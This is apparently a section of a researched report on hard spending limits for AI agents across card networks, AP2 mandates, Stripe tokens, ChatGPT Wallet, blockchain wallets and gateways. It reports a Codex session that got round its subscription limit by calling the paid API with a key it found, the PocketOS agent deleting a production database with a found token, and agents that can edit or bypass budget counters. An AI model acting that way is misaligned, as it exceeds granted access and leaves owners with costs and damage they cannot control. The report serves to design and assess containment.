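A spend cap at AWS or OpenAI covers only that company's own charges. A limit on the agent's means of payment can cover purchases from any number of sellers, and a bank or digital wallet can check a payment against it before money moves. But the limit controls only what the agent pays, which may be less than what its owner owes.

### Where a card limit can refuse a payment

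A card payment request goes from the seller to the seller's bank, then through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that provided the card. The payment has three stages:

1. In authorization, the seller asks the issuer to approve an amount. The issuer checks the card, the available money, signs of fraud and any limits on the card. It answers within seconds and, if it approves, places a hold on the amount.
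2. In clearing, the seller submits the final amount, often in a batch at the end of the day.
3. In settlement, the issuer pays the seller's bank through the network, usually within a few days.

A card limit can block a payment only at authorization. After that, the issuer normally has to pay the amount the seller submits for clearing, and can dispute a wrong amount only after paying.

Card issuers can enforce a limit faster than cloud providers because the seller includes the price in the payment request. If an agent tries to buy $80 shoes with $50 left on its card, the issuer can decline at once, without first collecting usage records.

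### How the final charge can exceed the limit

Some sellers don't know the final amount when they ask for approval. A US petrol station may ask the issuer to approve $1 and then clear a $60 charge for fuel. A restaurant gets approval for the bill and adds the tip later, and card networks have traditionally tolerated about 20% extra. Hotels and car-hire firms add extras after the customer leaves. The exchange rate on a foreign purchase can also change between approval and clearing.

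Subscriptions cause a different problem, because the seller stores the card details and keeps charging without the agent's involvement. Each charge usually needs its own authorization, so the issuer can still refuse it. But five $15-a-month subscriptions use up $75 of an agent's allowance every month until somebody cancels them. Replacing the card may not stop the charges, since the card networks run services that send sellers the new card details.

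Sometimes the issuer doesn't see the request before the sale. A card terminal on a plane can approve a small payment offline, and some sellers accept cards during an outage and request authorization later. An agent that shops online will seldom use an offline terminal, but it could buy from a seller that delays authorization.

If the issuer's systems are down, the network can approve payments on the issuer's behalf, which the industry calls stand-in processing. The network follows rules that the issuer set in advance. Those rules may include a maximum for each payment, but the network may not have the card's total spending for that month, so an agent could exceed a monthly limit during an outage.

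These gaps are usually small compared with the overspending that occurs when a cloud cap takes effect late. A tip adds a few dollars, while a one-day delay in capping spending on the stolen Gemini key would have cost about $41,000.

### Virtual cards

A virtual card is a card number that an issuer links to an existing account without producing a plastic card. Customers can typically create one for each agent and set a maximum per purchase or per month, a list of permitted sellers and an expiry date. The issuer checks these limits at authorization, along with its other checks.

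Limits on the type of seller only loosely restrict what an agent can buy. Card networks assign a category code to each seller, so a card that works only at supermarkets can be used to buy anything a supermarket sells, including gift cards.

A virtual card passes the refusal test, apart from the exceptions above. It passes the self-change test if the agent has only the card number and can't sign in to the issuer's app. Coverage depends on what else the agent can pay with. A virtual card with a $200 limit doesn't stop the agent from spending more if its browser is signed in to a shop that has the owner's main card on file.

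#### Debts that a card limit leaves in place

A virtual card with a $200 limit would have covered at most $200 of the DN42 operator's $6,531 bill. AWS charges after use, so the servers would have kept running and the operator would still have owed the rest.

A card limit works much better with a provider that charges in advance. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer described splitting an image and video job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One session used up its ChatGPT subscription allowance, then wrote scripts that called OpenAI's paid API with a key from a settings file in its working directory. On 19 July it made 1,917 requests, costing about $453. Auto-reload charged the developer's card three times, and the bill for July reached $812.47 despite a $600 limit on the organisation. OpenAI's limits were only alerts until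 22 July 2026, which is probably why this one didn't stop the spending.

A virtual card limited to $600 a month would have declined any recharge that took the month's total past $600. The agent's calls should then have failed once the remaining credit ran out. But prepayment doesn't rule out debt. In the case described in *$563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account*, the debt built up without a recharge that the bank could have declined.

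### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

An agent can stay within a card limit and still buy something its owner didn't want. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give sellers and payment companies proof that a purchase is what the owner wanted. It later donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to check the limits, even at a company that uses a language model for the rest of the transaction.

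AP2 puts spending limits in *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate covers one specific order. The seller checks the mandate for the goods, and the payment companies check a separate mandate for the payment.

In the documentation's example, a user wants a pair of limited-edition trainers for no more than $200 from one named shop. The agent has an hour to buy them, and the user doesn't need to be present for the purchase:

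1. The agent drafts the conditions. The user approves them on a screen that no language model controls, for example with a fingerprint, and this creates the signed open mandates. They include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
2. The agent finds the trainers for $199, and the shop signs the order with its final price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that order.
4. The credential provider, which supplies the user's payment details, checks the $199 payment against the user's conditions. If it passes, the provider issues a payment token.
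5. The shop checks the goods against the user's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.

If the price were $201, the credential provider would have to return an error instead of a token. The agent couldn't raise the maximum itself, because any change would invalidate the user's signature. AP2 therefore does very well at preventing an agent from changing its own limits. A hijacked agent could still draft overly generous conditions at the start, and the user might approve them without reading them.

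A shop that isn't sure an order meets the conditions can also send the agent back to get the user's approval. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* adds that the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but it leaves the dispute process to others.

#### Repeated purchases under one mandate

The $200 maximum in the trainers example applies to each payment, so the agent could buy five pairs at $199 unless somebody notices that it has already used the mandate. Under AP2, agents are not supposed to sign a second order until they have a receipt rejecting the first. AP2 allows credential providers, networks and payment processors to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require them to. Relying on the agent to follow the rule is surprising in a protocol that treats the agent as an attacker, since a hijacked agent is the most likely to ignore it.

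For repeated purchases, AP2 has a budget condition. If the agent has already spent *S* dollars under a mandate with a budget of *B*, a new payment of *x* dollars passes only if:

*S* + *x* ≤ *B*

This works if one company keeps the total *S* and updates it before considering the next payment. AP2 requires a running total but doesn't specify who keeps it. If two credential providers each keep their own total, an agent with a $200 budget could spend $200 through each. Users can reduce this risk by restricting the mandate to one card.

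The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example. The example budget is 1000.00, and the documentation doesn't specify whether that is in dollars or cents. If one developer writes 20000 to mean $200 and another company's software reads it as dollars, the agent gets a $20,000 budget. FIDO's working groups are continuing the standardisation and will hopefully fix this.

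### Stripe's shared payment tokens

The payment processor Stripe limits individual purchases with a shared payment token, which lets one seller charge a customer's stored card without seeing its number. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the token's maximum amount, currency and expiry. "Agent" here effectively means the business that runs the agent, because the token refers to a card stored in that business's Stripe account. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that sellers set the limits, but Stripe's own description is safer to rely on.

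Stripe records how much of the maximum the seller has taken, as the fields in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* show. A payment fails if the seller's token is expired or exhausted, according to the billing-software company Lago. The agent can also revoke a token at any time, which prevents new payments with it.

The token protects the customer well against a seller that charges more than the agreed price. It offers much less protection against an agent that buys too much, because Stripe tells agents to set each token's maximum to the total for that transaction. An agent can make 100 purchases of $10 by using 100 tokens, and the customer depends on the business running the agent to stop it. As of June 2026, these tokens were in private preview.

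### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 but quickly moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). OpenAI then built ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and launched it on 13 November 2026.

The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the seller sees the real card details. If the user doesn't approve, the network issues no token and the agent can't pay through the Wallet.

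Requiring the user to approve each purchase is a strong defence against an agent that buys something nobody asked for, but it isn't a hard limit, because the decision depends on a person. ChatGPT Wallet had no monthly maximum at launch, so a user could approve twenty $50 purchases in a month and spend $1,000. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, with limits on spending, categories or time periods, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026). Users will need hard limits much more once they no longer approve each purchase.

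OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises that users keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes. A dispute over a defective item would normally qualify. Coverage is less clear when the agent misunderstands the user and orders the wrong item. OpenAI keeps a record of what the user approved, which a bank could reasonably treat as evidence that the user authorized the purchase.

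### Visa's and Mastercard's agent programs

Visa and Mastercard announced Intelligent Commerce and Agent Pay, respectively, in the same week of April 2025. Both replace the card number with a token for a particular agent. The consumer can set conditions on the agent's purchases, such as a maximum amount, and the network checks each payment against them. The issuer then makes its usual decision. A payment that breaks the conditions should fail at authorization.

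The networks handle payments to millions of sellers, so they are well placed to enforce one limit across all of them, whereas Stripe's token covers a single seller and a cloud provider's cap covers only that provider. But customers can use a network's limit only if their agent's maker gives them a way to set it. OpenAI and Visa announced in June 2026 that they would bring payments into ChatGPT, according to The Cryptonomist's *OpenAI Visa ChatGPT payment integration lets AI buy on your behalf* (2026). The Wallet still launched five months later without a spending limit for users.

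The systems are also starting to overlap. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* reported that Stripe has extended its shared payment tokens to work with Visa's and Mastercard's.

### x402 and agent wallets

Cards suit purchases of at least a few dollars, because their fees make tiny payments uneconomical. An agent that pays a tenth of a cent for each web search needs something cheaper. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced x402 for this purpose in May 2025. The name comes from the web's error 402 (payment required). A payment usually works as follows:

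1. The agent requests a page or service.
2. The seller's server replies with error 402, a price and an address for the payment.
3. The agent's wallet signs a transfer of that amount, often in USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed transfer attached.
5. The seller, or a service working for it, checks the signature and the balance, submits the transfer to a blockchain and delivers what the agent bought.

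x402 has no monthly budget of its own. The seller sets the price, and the wallet's owner decides how much money to put in and what the wallet software will sign. If the wallet doesn't contain enough, the transfer fails. Some payment companies also refuse calls when an agent's wallet is empty, as Khan notes of the provider ATXP.

Some wallet companies add budgets. FluxaPay's *Spend Limit (per agent)* describes a monthly limit that covers all of an agent's x402 payments and resets on the first of the month. Once the agent exceeds it, the next payment needs the owner's explicit approval. Setting the limit to zero turns it off rather than blocking all spending.

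Another vendor's page, *Agent Configuration*, describes daily, monthly and per-payment limits and a list of permitted sellers. If the owner leaves the list empty, the agent can buy from anyone. The wallet can also refill automatically from the owner's main account, up to the daily limit. With a daily limit of $50 and no monthly limit, the agent could spend $1,500 in a 30-day month.

### Why a blockchain can refuse an overspend

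A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement. Its owners can store money in a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain and moves the money only under set conditions. One such condition is a spending permission, which lets an agent's key take up to a fixed amount per period. When the agent requests a transfer, the contract does the following:

1. If a new period has begun, it sets the amount spent to zero.
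2. It adds the requested transfer to the amount spent.
3. If the result is above the allowance, it refuses the transfer.
4. Otherwise, it records the new total and sends the money.

The computers agree on a single order for all transfers, so two requests can't both use the last $50. This avoids the race that makes spend caps hard to enforce across many servers. The contract also records the spending and moves the money in one operation, so there is no enforcement delay during which an agent could overshoot the limit. As with Google's caps, however, an agent can still spend one allowance just before a reset and another just after it.

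An agent can't raise its own limit if only the owner's key can change the permission, but the owner still has to choose a sensible amount. Many blockchain applications ask for an unlimited allowance so that users don't have to approve another later, and a user who agrees gives up the protection.

#### Gas

Blockchains such as Ethereum also charge for computation. Every operation has a fixed cost in units called gas. The sender states the most gas a transaction may use, *G*, and the highest price to pay for each unit, *P*. The fee is then at most:

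highest fee = *G* × *P*

The network rejects the transaction before running it if the account can't cover this amount. Suppose a transaction runs a program with an endless loop, and the sender has set a limit of 100,000 gas at 20 billionths of an ether (Ethereum's currency) per unit. The program stops when it has used 100,000 gas, and the sender loses at most 0.002 ether. The network undoes the program's changes but keeps the fee. If a program finishes early, the sender doesn't pay for the unused gas.

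A platform could use the same reservation procedure before a call to an AI model. It works particularly well on a blockchain because the network prices every step in advance and counts each one as it happens. A rented cloud server executes billions of steps a second, and counting each one would slow it down enormously. Gas also covers only computation on the blockchain, so a contract can't limit the bill for a server that an agent rents from AWS.

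#### What the owner gives up

Once a blockchain confirms a transfer, no bank can reverse it. If a seller takes $50 and sends nothing, the owner can ask for a refund but has no card issuer to dispute the charge with. Cardholders can dispute a charge, and in many countries the law also limits what they owe after fraud. The company behind a digital currency may be able to freeze stolen money, but that doesn't return it to the owner.

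The contract also can't check whether a purchase is legitimate. If somebody tricks an agent with a $200 permission into paying a thief, the contract will send up to $200. Restricting the permission to known addresses would help, but it would also prevent the agent from buying from new sellers.

### Consumer agents that buy through connected accounts

Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, can act for users across their apps and on the web. OpenAI documents approval steps for them instead of a spending limit. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot might detect a $300 price drop on a television the user recently bought, but it requests a refund only after the user approves.

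On 2 December, OpenAI made Dots available to Plus subscribers worldwide, but Wallet reached only those in the US. Dots also became able to sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

If a shop has the user's card on file, an agent signed in there may be able to place an order without a Wallet token. OpenAI may require approval for these orders too, but its own software would enforce that requirement, rather than a card network withholding a token. A cautious user could remove saved cards from shop accounts or replace them with a virtual card that has a low limit.

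Some sellers refuse agents. United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site, according to Constantin. Four months earlier, the payments company MoonPay had announced PayBox, a wallet for Claude and ChatGPT users that could be used to shop on Amazon, as Fortune (2026) reported. Sellers' fraud checks can also decline purchases that the user approved. These refusals stop spending, but they protect the seller's interests, and a user can't rely on them as a spending limit.

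### A $200 monthly allowance in three systems

An owner who wants an agent to spend no more than $200 a month can set that limit on a virtual card in the issuer's app and give the agent the card number.

AP2 requires more work from the owner. Its monthly setting permits one payment a month instead of capping the monthly total, and its budget doesn't reset. The owner would have to sign a new mandate each month with a $200 budget, payments on demand and an end date on the last day of the month. Its condition on specific goods doesn't support splitting a mandate across several orders, so the owner would also have to list permitted shops instead of items.

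The owner of a blockchain wallet gives the agent's key permission to spend up to 200 USDC a month. USDC has six decimal places, so the contract stores this limit as 200,000,000 units.

By the 20th, the agent has spent $150 and has $50 left. Each row in the table starts from that point.

| What the agent does next | Virtual card | AP2 mandate | Wallet permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to buy $80 shoes | The issuer declines | The credential provider returns an error | The contract refuses |
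| Places two $40 orders at once | The issuer should decline one | One fails if a single company keeps the total; otherwise both may pass, for a total of $230 | The contract refuses one |
| Orders a $45 meal, and the restaurant adds a $9 tip | The restaurant may clear $54, for a total of $204 | The same can happen if the underlying card payment allows it | The restaurant gets $45, and the contract refuses a separate $9 transfer |
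| Uses $300 of server time that the provider bills later | The issuer declines, but the owner owes $300 | The credential provider refuses, but the owner owes $300 | The contract refuses, but the owner owes $300 |
| Pays $50 for an order that never arrives | The owner can dispute the charge | The owner can dispute a card payment, with the signed order as evidence | The owner depends on the seller for a refund |

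For ordinary shopping, the virtual card is probably the best choice, because being able to dispute a $50 order matters more than going $4 over the limit. A wallet makes more sense for an agent that makes thousands of payments of a fraction of a cent, since nobody would bother to dispute one of them. For the $300 of server time, the owner needs a cap at the provider, because the agent has created the debt before any of these systems receives a payment request.

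## Limits that customers build for themselves

A customer may want to cap a single agent or set one budget across several AI providers. Some platforms now offer per-agent caps, but no provider can count what its competitors charge. Customers who need such limits build them into the agent's own program or into a gateway that its requests have to pass through. Some also move the agent into a separate account with very little network access.

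### Khan's catalog of budget overruns

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that handles the repeated calls to models and tools. In June 2026, Khan published a catalog of 63 confirmed budget overruns from 2023 to 2026 in 21 frameworks and related tools.

He chose projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars (user bookmarks) and either had a budget setting or had received a complaint about runaway costs. He then searched their public issue reports for terms such as "budget" and "infinite loop" and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Besides the 63 overruns, the 110 included 28 cases in which a maintainer acknowledged that a control was missing or broken, 14 requests for a control and 5 borderline cases.

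A second person, who hadn't seen Khan's labels, sorted the entries again into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, feature requests and statements by maintainers. The two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). But the figure of 63 comes from a separate grouping that these labels don't reproduce, so it is less certain than the kappa suggests. The two people agreed much less about causes, with a kappa of 0.44. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries. Another 11 involved a parent agent that divided its work among sub-agents.

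Khan picked projects partly because they had had cost problems, so the catalog can't show how common overruns are, and he doesn't claim that it does. He also checked 20 popular projects without that filter and found relevant reports in 12 of them. This makes it unlikely that only a few badly written frameworks have the problem, although one complaint was enough to count a project with thousands of users. The catalog also leaves out closed products and incidents that companies kept private, which may be why its largest loss, about $2,150, is far smaller than the $50,000 ledger bill.

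### Limits on steps and limits on dollars

Many frameworks let developers limit how many steps an agent takes. Khan tested such limits in three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, on an agent that had a budget of 2 cents and kept retrying a task. All three overspent in 30 of 30 runs because their limits count calls, regardless of what each call costs. In a similar test with a budget of about half a cent, spending under a step limit reached roughly 14 times the budget.

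Two other tools tracked the cost in dollars and still overspent every time. They added up the cost after each call, so they allowed the call that exceeded the budget and stopped only the next one. Khan's own library reserved the maximum cost before each call and never overspent. He ran this test at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical, so the 30 runs are closer to one repeated run than to 30 independent ones. His library also stayed within budget in another 160 runs, most at settings that vary the answers more.

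### How two sub-agents overspend one budget

Sub-agents that share a budget can run into the same race as servers that share a spending total. Suppose two sub-agents have $1 left between them and each is about to make a 60-cent call:

1. Sub-agent A reads the counter. It shows $1, so A sends its call and waits for the model to answer.
2. While A waits, the program runs sub-agent B. The counter still shows $1, because A hasn't recorded its cost yet, so B sends its call too.
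3. A's answer arrives, and A subtracts 60 cents, leaving 40.
4. B's answer arrives, and B subtracts 60 cents. The budget is now overspent by 20 cents.

A model can take many seconds to answer, which leaves plenty of time for this to happen. Reserving the 60 cents under a lock before A sends its call prevents it, because B then finds only 40 cents left.

Khan reproduced the race condition with three sub-agents. Each call cost 23 units (thousandths of a cent), and the program estimated 31 in advance. He compared an unlocked counter with three stricter designs, and tested one of those three at two budgets.

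| Design | Budget | Sub-agents allowed to run | Total spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock, in Python | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 | 1 (much shorter prompt) | 0 of 30 |
| Separate share for each sub-agent, in Rust | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate share for each sub-agent, in Rust | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

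The unlocked counter overspends only when the three calls together cost more than the budget. A developer who tests it with a budget of 69 units or more won't notice the fault.

Khan used the programming language Rust because its compiler can ensure that only one part of a program holds a given value. Code that uses his library won't compile if it copies a budget or keeps using one after handing it to a sub-agent, so developers don't have to remember to use a lock. The cap is no stricter than one enforced by a correctly locked counter, and most of the frameworks in his catalog use Python, which has no such check.

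#### The cost of reserving too much

The locked counter reserved 31 units for each call, so a budget of 60 units allowed only one call, although two calls at 23 units each would have fit. The divided budget gave each sub-agent 20 units, so none of them could run.

These estimates were fairly tight. Khan's default method reserves an average of about six times the actual cost, and a median of 2.5 times. In a live test, he gave a program 5 cents for 40 small tasks. It completed 22 and refused the other 18 with nearly a cent left, enough for about five more.

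By Khan's figures, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would reserve about $3,000 a day to spend $500. The company gets the difference back as each call ends, but on a prepaid account it still needs more credit on hand. Counting the tokens exactly before each call brings the reservation close to the real cost but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds. That delay may not matter for an agent that works overnight, but it would annoy someone waiting for a reply.

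#### Why a counter in the agent's program is weak

Even a correct counter does badly on the three tests if it runs inside the agent's program. The platform doesn't refuse anything, and an agent that can write and run code can often edit the counter, or ignore it and call the model with a key from its settings file. The Codex session that wrote scripts to call OpenAI's API would have bypassed a counter inside Codex this way.

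Khan recommends the provider's own cap to customers who use a single provider, since the agent's code can't bypass it. His counter also works only within one running program. A company that runs ten copies of an agent, each with a $50 budget, can spend $500.

### Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, January 2026) proposes a broader scheme. It responds to incidents such as one in late 2025, when two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

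A contract specifies an agent's input and output, the tools it may use, its budget, its time limit, what counts as success and when to stop. The budget can set separate limits on tokens, calls, searches and money. A monitor outside the agent checks the totals after each action and halts the agent when any total reaches its limit.

When several agents share a budget *B*, the scheme first sets aside a reserve *R*, typically 10–15%. If nobody knows which agent has the hardest job, each of the *n* agents gets an equal share:

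share = (*B* − *R*) / *n*

With 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and three agents, each agent gets 30,000. If the first one finishes after using 12,000, its remaining 18,000 go back to the pool. Together with the 10,000 in reserve, that gives the agents still working another 28,000 to draw on. An agent may also write contracts for sub-agents, as long as their budgets don't add up to more than it has.

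A sub-agent's spending has to count against every budget above it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, charges each operation to the agent that performs it and to all of that agent's ancestors. Before each model call, it also reserves the maximum the call could use. If a connection breaks and the call's usage is unknown, it charges the full reservation, so that any error in the total is an overcount.

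#### The four experiments

In Ye and Tan's first experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. The pair had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds with a contract, compared with no token limit and up to six rounds without one. The contract cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The pair solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

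Besides the token limit, the agents with contracts had half as many rounds and received regular messages about their remaining budget. These two differences probably produced the saving, mostly by cutting short a few very long runs. The token limit probably contributed little, because average use under the contract was far below 50,000 and the limit can rarely have stopped anything.

The second experiment gave 50 research topics to a chain of three agents. The agents' budgets never added up to more than the total, which Ye and Tan count as zero violations. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it, an overshoot of 40%.

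The other two experiments dealt more with quality than with containment. In one, a model solved 70% of 50 logic puzzles without extended reasoning and 86% with moderate reasoning and more time. In the other, which used 24 crisis-communication tasks, agents with a quality target and a limit on rounds used 23% fewer tokens to produce work of similar quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own draft and never submitted it.

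#### Limits between calls

The agent that reached 56,000 tokens shows that the scheme can enforce a limit between calls but not during one. The monitor receives a call's token count only when the call ends, so it can refuse the next call, but the customer already owes for the one that just finished. Ye and Tan say that stopping a call partway would require changes by the AI companies, such as a way to interrupt a model and keep its partial answer.

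Until then, customers can limit the loss from one call by setting a maximum length for the answer, though the losses add up when many calls run at once.

### Gateways that price each request

A gateway can run on a machine that the agent doesn't control, which makes the gateway's counter much harder for the agent to change. Anthropic offers a gateway that companies run themselves. As of November 2026, it can cap each developer's daily, weekly or monthly spending on Claude. All requests use one shared credential, so without these caps one developer's agents could use up the whole company's budget.

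For each request, the gateway looks up the developer's spending and caps in a database. If the developer is over any cap, the gateway returns error 429 with an instruction not to retry. Otherwise it forwards the request and adds the estimated cost to the developer's spending after the answer arrives. It also counts cancelled answers, at about one token per four characters sent, so an agent can't avoid the cap by cancelling early. The gateway prices models it doesn't recognise at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

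A cap on a group applies to each member separately. If a company sets a cap of $100 a day for its 40 contractors, they can spend $4,000 a day in total.

Companies also have to decide what happens if the database fails. By default, Anthropic's gateway lets requests through uncounted, so that a database fault doesn't stop everyone's work. This means it fails the refusal test during an outage, and an agent running overnight could spend for hours before anyone noticed. A company that cares more about the cap can set the gateway to refuse requests instead.

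#### PayPal's gateway

PayPal built a gateway on Envoy, an open-source program that relays network traffic. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and handled about 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models.

Applications that use the gateway's main interface never hold an AI company's key. They send PayPal's own credential, and the gateway supplies the key when it forwards the request. If an agent copies its credential and tries to call a model directly, the AI company will refuse the request because the credential works only at the gateway.

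The gateway counts each person's spending on each model and adds up the relevant counters when it checks a budget. A new budget includes spending from earlier in the current period. If a developer has spent $400 on the largest models by the 20th and an administrator then sets a $300 monthly cap on those models, the gateway immediately blocks the developer from using them but leaves cheaper models available. To avoid surprises, PayPal first runs new budgets in "shadow mode", which records the requests they would have blocked but lets them through. If the service that makes these decisions fails, the gateway refuses requests.

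These budgets cover people, including those who work through another platform. PayPal governs registered applications separately, so the budgets may not cover an agent that runs as an application rather than for a particular person.

Sasidharan and colleagues measured the delay that the gateway adds before a request reaches the model. At over 2,200 requests a second, the median delay was 4 milliseconds, and 99% of requests were delayed by 11 milliseconds or less. The test used a simulated model and left out the handling of answers. They didn't measure how far spending can exceed a budget, which matters more for containing agents.

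Both gateways check the budget before a call and record the cost afterwards, and neither one's documentation describes reserving money in between. This could allow the race condition in Khan's experiment. If a developer is $1 below a cap and 50 sub-agents each send a $3 call at the same moment, all 50 could pass and exceed the cap by $149.

### Closing the other routes

A gateway limits an agent only if the agent can't reach outside services without it. The customer can run the agent in its own account, on a machine that holds none of the company's other files, and restrict the network so that the machine reaches the gateway and little else. The PocketOS agent deleted the production database with a token it found in an unrelated file, and that file wouldn't have been on such a machine.

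*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) describes such a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, the software many companies use to run programs across a group of servers. The design assumes that an attacker has taken full control of the agent. The network blocks all outgoing traffic except to the gateway, one AI model and the service that looks up web addresses. The agent has no direct route to the interface that controls the servers, so it has to send every change through the gateway.

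The gateway checks the details of a request as well as the type of action. It might allow an agent to change how many copies of an application are running but refuse to set the number to zero. Kubernetes checks the same rule again, in case the agent gets around the gateway with a stolen token. Podala Narasimha also proposes budgets for tool calls, changes, tokens and money, and a "circuit breaker" that calls in a person after several failed repairs of the same application. The circuit breaker would stop an agent that keeps restarting an application when the fault is in its database.

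The example network rules let the agent contact Amazon's Bedrock service directly, so the gateway can't count what the agent spends on models there. To enforce a token or money budget, the customer would have to remove that route and send model calls through the gateway too, which is optional in the design.

With that change, the design would do well on all three tests. For instance, the DN42 agent could have started its five large servers only if the gateway had forwarded the request. But this is a judgement about a plan, since Podala Narasimha leaves to future work the experiments that would measure how often attacks succeed and how much the controls slow an agent down.

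Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. An agent without web access can't read online documentation, so people will be tempted to reopen the network to get work done.

### Approving one exact action

A gateway can also hold an action until a person approves it. In Podala Narasimha's design, the reviewer sees who asked for the action, its exact details and a preview of the result. The approval expires, and the gateway ties it to a hash, a short code computed from the tool's name and the details of the request. If the agent gets approval to restart the checkout application and then tries to restart the payments application, the hash doesn't match and the gateway blocks the restart.

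The fingerprint alone doesn't stop an agent from repeating the approved action before the approval expires. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, adds a permit that works only once. The software uses up the permit before it runs the tool, and a failed attempt doesn't restore it. If someone approves one email to one address, the agent therefore can't send it twice, but it has to ask again if the first attempt fails.

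These methods limit the agent to what the person approved, but people approve too much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, but when 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones, only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

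The testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own work was at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, far more than the testers did, but still let through about one in nine.

People also approve purchases they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. The 34 people who reviewed every action allowed 40% of the unrequested ones, and 11 of the 34 let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

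Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group let through even more of the unrequested actions, about 60%, mostly because they chose "ask" and then said yes. Yan later added some participants to this group without random assignment, so the comparison between the groups is a little less reliable. A "never" rule would have worked as a hard limit, but participants chose it for only 16 of their 140 rules.

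## Why providers leave hard limits out

Customers build their own limits partly because providers went so long without offering any. Providers have publicly given several reasons for this, which are easier to check than the other reasons critics suspect.

### Availability

Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, doesn't turn services off by default when a customer passes a budget. The extra charges may come from a sudden rise in users rather than a bug. Firebase's *Avoid surprise bills* warns that customers don't want an app to shut down "when you need it to work the most". For example, a shop that based its cap on an ordinary month's usage would reach that cap when sales were unusually high.

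Customers have taken their own sites down by setting hard spending limits. In *Is the App Engine daily spending limit still getting enforced*, a customer of App Engine, an older Google service for running websites, describes visiting a site and finding only a quota message. The site had reached the $50 daily limit in its settings.

Google's mandatory tier caps on the Gemini API, which began in April 2026, drew complaints. In a forum post on *Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps*, Donald asked, "Why can't google cloud / ai just charge us and let us pay?" A month later, Jonathan wrote in a post titled *Urgent* that the caps had held up his company's production release for several days. The company's app used Gemini for live voice conversations, and Google had warned that the company had reached 80% of its monthly cap. On Tier 1, which has a $250 cap, that left about $50.

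A provider's own mistake can have the same effect. In March 2026 Google wrongly moved some customers from Tier 3 to Tier 1, and the lower rate limits caused outages in their live products. Google fixed the error and apologised, according to the thread *Automatically downgraded from Tier 3 to Tier 1*.

Donald and Jonathan objected to caps that Google had chosen and that they couldn't quickly raise. Neither asked Google to withdraw optional caps. Availability is therefore a poor argument for refusing to offer caps at all, though it is a good one against forcing a low cap on everybody. The hosting company Deno promised optional hard limits by October 2025 because it wanted to protect customers from surprise bills without "automatically suspending traffic" against their wishes.

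Willison replies that he expects most customers would rather see errors than a surprise $10,000 bill. He cites no survey evidence, and this can't be true of a company that loses $100,000 in an hour offline. But providers already interrupt customers for their own reasons. An OpenAI customer points out in *How to set organization usage limits* that daily rate limits break apps, and argues that developers should be able to set a dollar limit instead.

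### Stored data

Customers pay for stored files every month, even if nobody opens them. The provider would have to delete the files to stop the bill completely, and a business that keeps its customers' photographs would much rather pay. Advertising platforms can offer budgets more easily because an advert costs nothing once it stops running.

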